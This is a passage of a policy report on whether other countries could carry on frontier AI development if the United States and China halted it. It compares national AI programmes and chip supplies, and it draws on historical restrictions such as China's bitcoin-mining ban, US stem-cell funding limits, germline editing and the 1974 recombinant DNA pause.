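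South Korea's government runs a contest to produce models that can rival American and Chinese ones. It chose five teams in 2025 and eliminated two, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the contest's rule that teams build their models independently. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined, but the science ministry eliminated it in August, leaving teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

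Motif had the most capable model as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Motif 3 scored 47, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

Motif lost because the index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. The ministry seems to have converted scores roughly in proportion, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became a lead of about four points in the contest. Experts' scores counted for up to 35 points, including 15 for each project's wider impact, and users' scores for up to 25, as 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. LG won the expert round and the vote by ordinary citizens. South Korea's government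 seems to care at least as much about models that its own companies will use as about the frontier, since it would have kept Motif if it cared only about the frontier.

That may be changing. The ministry is discussing a new support system for top-tier models that goes beyond its existing methods, according to 안's *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (2026). 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to choose two final teams at the end of 2026.

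All of this runs on Nvidia chips. The ministry promised the finalists about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, up from 768. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies over several years. But if the US cut off the supply, South Korea could retaliate in a way few other countries could match, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips need.

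### The United Arab Emirates' money and licensed chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has capital, cheap energy and a government that doesn't have to win elections. The country has no general AI law. Abu Dhabi set up a council by law in January 2024 to direct AI policy and investment, and two months later created MGX, a state-backed fund that aims to manage more than $100 billion.

Much of the money supports American AI. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building a large data centre, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to run. The data centre's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and it is part of a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. A country can host large data centres without being able to decide what companies train in them.

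Emirati institutes have also trained their own models. Falcon 180B was among the best open-weight models when Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released it in September 2023, but the institute had trained it on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Two years later, a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The university has since trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, but it is far smaller than the largest Chinese open-weight models.

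The United States controls the UAE's supply of chips more directly than Europe's or South Korea's, because exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security conditions. If the United States stopped frontier development and wanted the UAE to stop too, it could refuse further licences.

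### India's many small projects

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years. India has no AI act, and the government's guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws. The mission pays part of the cost when start-ups and researchers rent chips from private companies. Those companies offer chips from the American firms Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

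The news agency ANI reports in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that by August 2026 the Indian government had chosen 20 proposals for domestic models and approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects. Only about 1,060 chips running all year would provide that many chip-hours (9.3 million ÷ 8,760 hours).

The best-known results are two models from the start-up Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which a minister described to parliament in July (*IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India. The government may take 1% to 2% of the company in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, that stake would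 be worth $15 million to $30 million.

In November 2026 Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that reliance on foreign models could make India a "digital colony" (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)). That month Sarvam also faced criticism for offering to run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for its customers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan mainly blame government policy, arguing in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that India backs selected companies without building the industry around them.

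### Five more countries

| Country | Main law | Public money | Best-known domestic models | Foreign chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030 | Google DeepMind's, but the company is American-owned | Its main public AI supercomputer uses 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| France | EU AI Act | About €2.5 billion from the France 2030 plan | Mistral's | Mistral buys from Nvidia |
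| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025, without fines | At least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for AI and chips by 2030 | SoftBank's Sarashina, Preferred Networks' PLaMo | Mostly Nvidia, though the state is funding a chipmaker, Rapidus |
| Canada | No general AI law, since a bill lapsed in January 2025 | C$2 billion for computing, announced in 2024 | Cohere's Command | Mostly Nvidia |
| Saudi Arabia | No general AI law | The state's investment fund owns the AI company Humain | ALLaM, an Arabic model | American licences, including one for up to 35,000 GB300s |

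Many of Google DeepMind's leading researchers work in London, so Britain has more frontier expertise than any other country in the table. But Google owns the models and controls the chips. If American law stopped Google's frontier work, the British government would have to hire the researchers and find them new computers to continue it. Britain has instead tied its programme more closely to America's. When the two governments signed a technology agreement in September 2025, a White House official said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" (The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*).

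Japan is the only one of the five with a serious plan to make advanced processors. Its chipmaker Rapidus aims to begin mass production in 2027. Even if it succeeds, it will need years to produce large quantities, and it will still use foreign machines.

### How the programmes compare in computing power

The table measures some of these programmes in H100 equivalents, the unit that Cottier and Bye used for Chinese data centres. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip, such as the B200 or GB300, counts as 2.5 H100s, and Europe's centres are assumed to use chips at least that fast. India's chips count as one H100 each, which probably overstates their performance.

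| Programme or site | Chips | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's approved computing time, spread over a year | 1,060 | 1,000 | Approved |
| South Korea's support for its finalists | 1,000, possibly for each of three teams | 2,500 to 7,500 | Late 2026 |
| Mistral's purchase of March 2026 | 13,800 | 35,000 | Financed |
| Huawei's site in Horinger, China | 113,000 | 81,000 | Running |
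| G42's American licence of November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 | Authorised |
| One large European gigafactory | 100,000 | 250,000 | Planned for about 2028 |
| Nvidia's promise to South Korea | 260,000 | 650,000 | Over several years |
| Colossus 2, United States | Not comparable | 1.1 million | Running |

Some of these programmes could match a large Chinese data centre. But South Korea's chips will be spread across the government and several companies, some of which want them for factories and cars. Only a small share would go to training frontier models unless the government intervened.

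### Train a model or adapt one

The final training run is only part of the cost of building a model from scratch. DeepSeek said the final run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of chips. India's approved computing time would cover three runs of that size, though V3 is now two years old.

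Owning the computers costs far more. Mistral borrowed $830 million to pay for its 13,800 chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*), or about $60,000 a chip. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost about $6 billion before any training began. Developers also need the right to use their training data, and some countries' copyright laws allow this more freely than others.

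Adapting an open-weight model can cost a thousandth as much as training a large model from scratch. Renting 256 chips for two weeks at $3 an hour costs about $260,000, which could pay for substantial further training in a local language. The country immediately gets a model close to the best open ones and can run it on its own computers. The main drawbacks are that its engineers don't learn how to train a large model themselves, can't fully check what the original developer trained it to do, and rely on that developer to keep publishing models.

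If the United States and China stopped, countries that only adapt others' models would have nothing new to adapt. South Korea's independence rule makes its teams' models weaker in the short run, because the teams can't start from the best Chinese parameters, but they gain the skills to continue development. After a halt, the best approach would probably combine the two strategies. A South Korean or French laboratory could download Kimi K3, continue training it and use it to help design a successor.

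### Whether anyone could take over the frontier

There is good evidence that AI development would continue if both the United States and China stopped. Segal counts 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European. By August 2026, Epoch AI had classed all four models in South Korea's second round as notable. Governments on several continents now have AI budgets and laws, and companies in their countries expect to keep building models.

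Moving the frontier is much harder. Suppose the best third country were 12 months behind when the leaders stopped, and then moved at a quarter of its old speed. It would take four years to pass them (12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 months), or two years at half speed. South Korea seems the most likely to pass them, followed by France with help from the rest of Europe, but neither has shown that it can advance without new American and Chinese models to learn from.

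The speed would depend mostly on whether the United States let Nvidia sell its chips abroad. If it did, unsold chips and perhaps American researchers could go to these countries, and the UAE could redirect money from American companies to its own. A government that gave up the lead for safety would have a strong reason to prevent this, and so would China if it had stopped too. If sales were blocked, most of these countries would have to work with the chips they already had.

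A coalition would have better prospects. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan already supply much of the equipment, manufacturing, memory and materials behind Nvidia's chips, and together they could probably build a supply chain without Nvidia eventually. But the Dutch company ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and chip factories also use other American machines and design software. Replacing all of these could take many years, and the members would have to defy Washington, which protects several of them militarily.

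### Little say for everyone else

Aditya Vashistha, a computer scientist at Cornell, complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI "is built, tested, and governed". In digital technology more broadly, the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules.

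The complaint is most justified for countries with small markets and no part in the chip supply chain. The EU can keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people and fine its developer. The Netherlands and South Korea could hold up chip production. A small African or Asian country has neither kind of leverage, and its citizens may still lose jobs to AI or be attacked by it. The Paris Call gave a few more governments a voice, but not control over what the leading companies train.

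Governments with little influence have a reason to fund their own models even when foreign ones are better and cheaper. They would also have a reason to resent a halt that Washington and Beijing negotiated without them. Such a halt would last only if the countries that could eventually catch up cooperated, and South Korea or France might ask for a lot in return for giving up that chance.

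## What happened when one country restricted a technology

No country has halted frontier AI development, so the best evidence of how other countries would respond if one did comes from restrictions on other technologies. Some of the restricted work moved abroad or continued in secret, and some stopped almost everywhere. Regulators and courts have also limited how companies train and sell AI, though these limits fall well short of a halt.

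### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays new coins to whoever solves it. China had more of this computing power than any other country until 2021, when Beijing banned mining. The government gave financial stability and energy conservation as its reasons, according to *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

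*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's Bitcoin mining power fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share before its crackdown. Reported mining in mainland China dropped to effectively zero. But miners shipped many of their machines abroad, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that the world total had almost fully recovered by late December. The total set a new record in February 2022. The ban therefore reduced mining worldwide for about six months.

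The table gives each country's share of the world total. The figures up to January 2022 are from Cambridge, and those for mid-2026 are an industry estimate from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026).

| Country | Shortly before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | roughly 38% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
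| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero to 22% in September 2021. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had worked in secret over the summer, using software that made them appear to be in other countries, and stopped hiding their location once they felt safe. The fall in the world total shows that most Chinese machines did switch off in June, so part of the summer's recovery probably came from Chinese machines restarting.

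By mid-2026 miners in China were making about 115 quintillion guesses a second, according to Philpot. Just before the ban, China's legal industry made roughly 74 quintillion, if it had 38% of the total at the time. Newer machines are far more efficient, so the increase doesn't mean more machines are running. But the ban has not ended mining in China, even after five years and a continuing crackdown in Xinjiang.

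Bitcoin's design helped mining move to other countries. The network pays out new coins at a nearly fixed rate, however many miners there are, so when Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more for the same amount of computing.

### American limits on stem-cell money

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves) that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and obtaining them usually destroys the embryo. Researchers could still use private or state money for any other stem-cell research.

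Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American scientists would have published without the restriction. They compared the number of papers citing the field's founding work with the number citing early work on RNA interference, a genetic discovery from the same period that the policy did not affect. American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered from 2004 to 2007. Scientists at elite universities found other funding, and some Americans worked with partners abroad.

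*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect over the decade. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two results are compatible. Scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major study in 1998, so a shortfall in those years barely changes the total for the decade.

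American states replaced some of the federal money, spending $250 million in 2007 alone, and research became concentrated in the states that paid. Foreign governments saw an opportunity. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. According to HHS (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, introduced a narrower restriction in January 2026. It stopped approving new cell lines but let researchers keep using the existing ones.

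Some countries went further than the United States and made much of this research illegal. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Japan and Italy. Together, these countries contributed 28% of papers on other stem cells but 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells. The bans therefore seem to have cut their embryonic research by more than half, while the field kept growing elsewhere.

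### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because the girls could pass any mistakes on to their own children. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, according to *Human genome editing*.

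*Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* recounts that China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for serious cases. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, said he planned a similar experiment, but no birth followed. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of national policies, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted them. Eight years after the twins' birth, the only other announced birth from an edited embryo is that of a third child from He's own experiment.

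The restraint has held partly because few people need embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose one without it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to couples who would pass a disease to every embryo.

Clinicians also can't make the procedure safe yet. An edit may reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and clinicians can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, forbids companies from using them on embryos meant for pregnancy.

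But scientists never agreed to stop for good. At the 2018 summit where He Jiankui presented his work, the organisers called trials too risky but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Laboratory research went on in several countries. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) calls recent American work on embryos exciting and asks for a temporary moratorium on using it to make babies. In 2025, three gene-therapy organisations had asked for a ten-year moratorium, according to Foong (2025) in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

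Companies are now challenging the restraint on editing embryos. Two American start-ups that hoped to do this have closed, but the founder of one has started another, Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). A reporter told KQED that another start-up, Preventive, was looking at places outside the United States, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. If Preventive goes ahead there, other governments will have to decide whether to punish citizens who travel for the procedure.

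### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The request had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have ignored it.

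The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists still could not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the NIH made similar rules a condition of its funding. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

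Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Many of the laboratories depended on the same public funders, and none had a product to sell. The scientists who asked for the pause also stopped their own experiments, which made the request credible, and they had a plan for resuming the work.

Within four years scientists could make money from the technology, and they started looking for ways around the rules. In 1978 several teams were trying to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its experiments to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it had no access to a secure enough laboratory in the United States. The start-up Genentech beat the Harvard team by building the insulin gene from chemicals, which required much less containment than copying it from human cells. As a private company, Genentech was not bound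 by the NIH's rules anyway.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block a leading AI product. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for using such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy.

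The block lasted four weeks. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Italians also searched more for tools that get around such blocks.

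OpenAI continued its research in the United States throughout the block, so the block is weak evidence about whether a government could stop frontier development. OpenAI kept its Italian customers but gave up some control over data, which shows that a country with a medium-sized market can win concessions on how a company treats its users.

### Copyright law and where companies train

Developers train models on copies of books, articles and images, most of which belong to someone. Legal systems differ a good deal, so if one country's courts treated that copying as illegal, companies would have a strong reason to train elsewhere.

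| Place | Copying works to train a commercial model | Whether owners can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal if a court considers it fair use | Not if the use is fair |
| European Union | Legal under a 2019 directive if the developer has lawful access | Yes, by opting out in a way that machines can read |
| Japan | Legal under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act if the purpose is not to enjoy the work | No, but the copying must not unreasonably harm them |
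| United Kingdom | Needs permission, because the exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes |
| China | No specific exception, and the 2023 Interim Measures tell developers to respect intellectual property | Unsettled |

American judges decide fair use case by case. They consider factors such as whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. Three early rulings, all in 2025, mostly favoured developers.

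In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a judge rejected the fair-use defence of Ross, a small company that had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to train a competing search tool. The tool did not generate text. Ross had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The payment was large, but Anthropic could afford it, having announced $13 billion of new investment the same month. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

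Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for Meta, because the authors suing it had given almost no evidence that its models harmed their sales. He warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model could flood the market with competing books. Future plaintiffs with better evidence might therefore win.

The outcome of the British case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* depended partly on where the model was trained. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability, a London company, of training its image generator on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain; Stability had used Amazon's computers in the United States. Getty then argued that the finished model was itself an illegal copy brought into the country. The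 High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the photographs. It found only limited trademark infringement, where generated images had reproduced Getty's watermark.

A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. The court held that a model that can reproduce song lyrics does contain copies of them, and that the European exception does not cover those copies. If higher courts agree, training abroad will give developers less protection in Europe, because the copies inside a model would be subject to copyright law wherever people used it. The EU's AI Act also reaches training abroad. It requires developers who sell models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, and its preamble says this should apply wherever they train.

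None of these rulings stopped a frontier developer from training or forced one to move. Copyright has mostly changed what developers pay for. Anthropic, for example, bought millions of printed books and scanned them, and several companies have signed licences with publishers. Japan's copyright exception has been in force since 2019 and is among the most generous in the world, yet no leading American or Chinese company has moved its main training there. This suggests that copyright does not determine where frontier work happens, and access to chips and capital seems to matter far more.

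### Why some work moved and some stopped

The table compares the four older technologies with frontier AI on five variables that might explain the difference. The scores are judgements, not measurements.

| | Bitcoin mining | Stem cells | Gene-edited babies | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Moved | Partly moved, then recovered | Restraint has held | Restraint held briefly | |
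| Profit from continuing | High | Low at first | Low | Low | Very high |
| Cost of moving | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low for people and models, high for data centres |
| Visibility | Medium | High | Low until a birth | High | High for large data centres, low for the research inside |
| Dependence on scarce inputs | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Very high |
| Shared fear of harm | Low | Low | High | High | Medium |

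The clearest difference between the cases is whether people in other countries shared the fear behind the restriction. Many Americans objected to stem-cell research because it destroyed embryos, but few people elsewhere thought the research put them in danger, so other governments had no reason to restrict it too. In contrast, scientists in many countries feared that bacteria would escape or that children would be harmed. Profit matters too, though early stem-cell research moved abroad even though it made little money. Fear of recombinant DNA faded just as the technology became profitable, so it is hard to tell which change weakened the restraint. Four cases are also far too few to rule out coincidence.

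The cost of moving does not by itself explain which activities move abroad when a country restricts them. A clinic that edits embryos could move more easily than a warehouse full of mining computers, but so far no such clinic has moved.

Frontier AI resembles bitcoin mining in the profit it offers. Many researchers and members of the public fear AI, but leaders disagree about the danger, and many of those who fear AI also fear a rival's lead. Judging by profit and fear alone, one country's halt would probably not spread to others. A serious accident could change that. China already had guidelines against implanting edited embryos in 2018, but it was He Jiankui's experiment that led it to make the practice a crime, about two years later.

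The main reason to expect AI to turn out differently is that it depends on scarce inputs. None of the four older technologies needed anything as hard to replace as advanced chips, so their history doesn't show how much a shortage would slow AI development. Bitcoin offers limited evidence, because miners need cheap electricity. In Iran, mining fell from about 9 quintillion guesses a second to 2 quintillion after American and Israeli strikes damaged the power supply in February 2026, and it had not recovered by the summer, according to Philpot. That is a larger drop than China's ban on mining has caused in five years. Export controls on chips also restrict an input that developers need, though a government can relax them.

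Some parts of AI development are easier to move abroad than others. Researchers can emigrate and companies can copy a trained model in minutes, while a large data centre takes years to build. Some sites abroad already have the power connections, though. Philpot reports that publicly listed bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and many of them plan to convert mining sites.

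### Where the comparisons mislead

AI development would probably take longer to recover than the six months Bitcoin mining took. Miners only had to plug in the same machines somewhere else, whereas AI developers have to keep inventing better methods. The remaining miners also earned more and lost nothing when Chinese miners left. If American AI companies stopped, their rivals would gain customers but lose the models and research they learn from.

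The stopping country's share of the world's computing power also matters. After China's miners switched off, the rest of the world had to increase its mining power by about 60% to restore the old total (1 ÷ 0.62). The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If all of that stopped, other countries would have to quadruple theirs to restore the total.

The American stem-cell policy withdrew federal funding but did not ban the research. The equivalent for AI would be to cancel federal research grants, which would have little effect because the industry runs on private capital. Germany and Japan are better comparisons for a legal halt, and their share of the research fell. However, they had much smaller shares of the field than the United States has of AI, so other countries hardly needed their help to continue.

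The two cases of restraint may make stopping AI look easier than it is. Governments saw no military need for gene-edited babies, but they do see military value in AI, as at least one did in recombinant DNA. While Western biologists were pausing their experiments in 1974, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. The Soviet government had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and other governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors defected in 1989. A country could also publicly stop its companies from developing AI and continue the work in a military laboratory, though data centres would be harder to hide than biological weapons laboratories.
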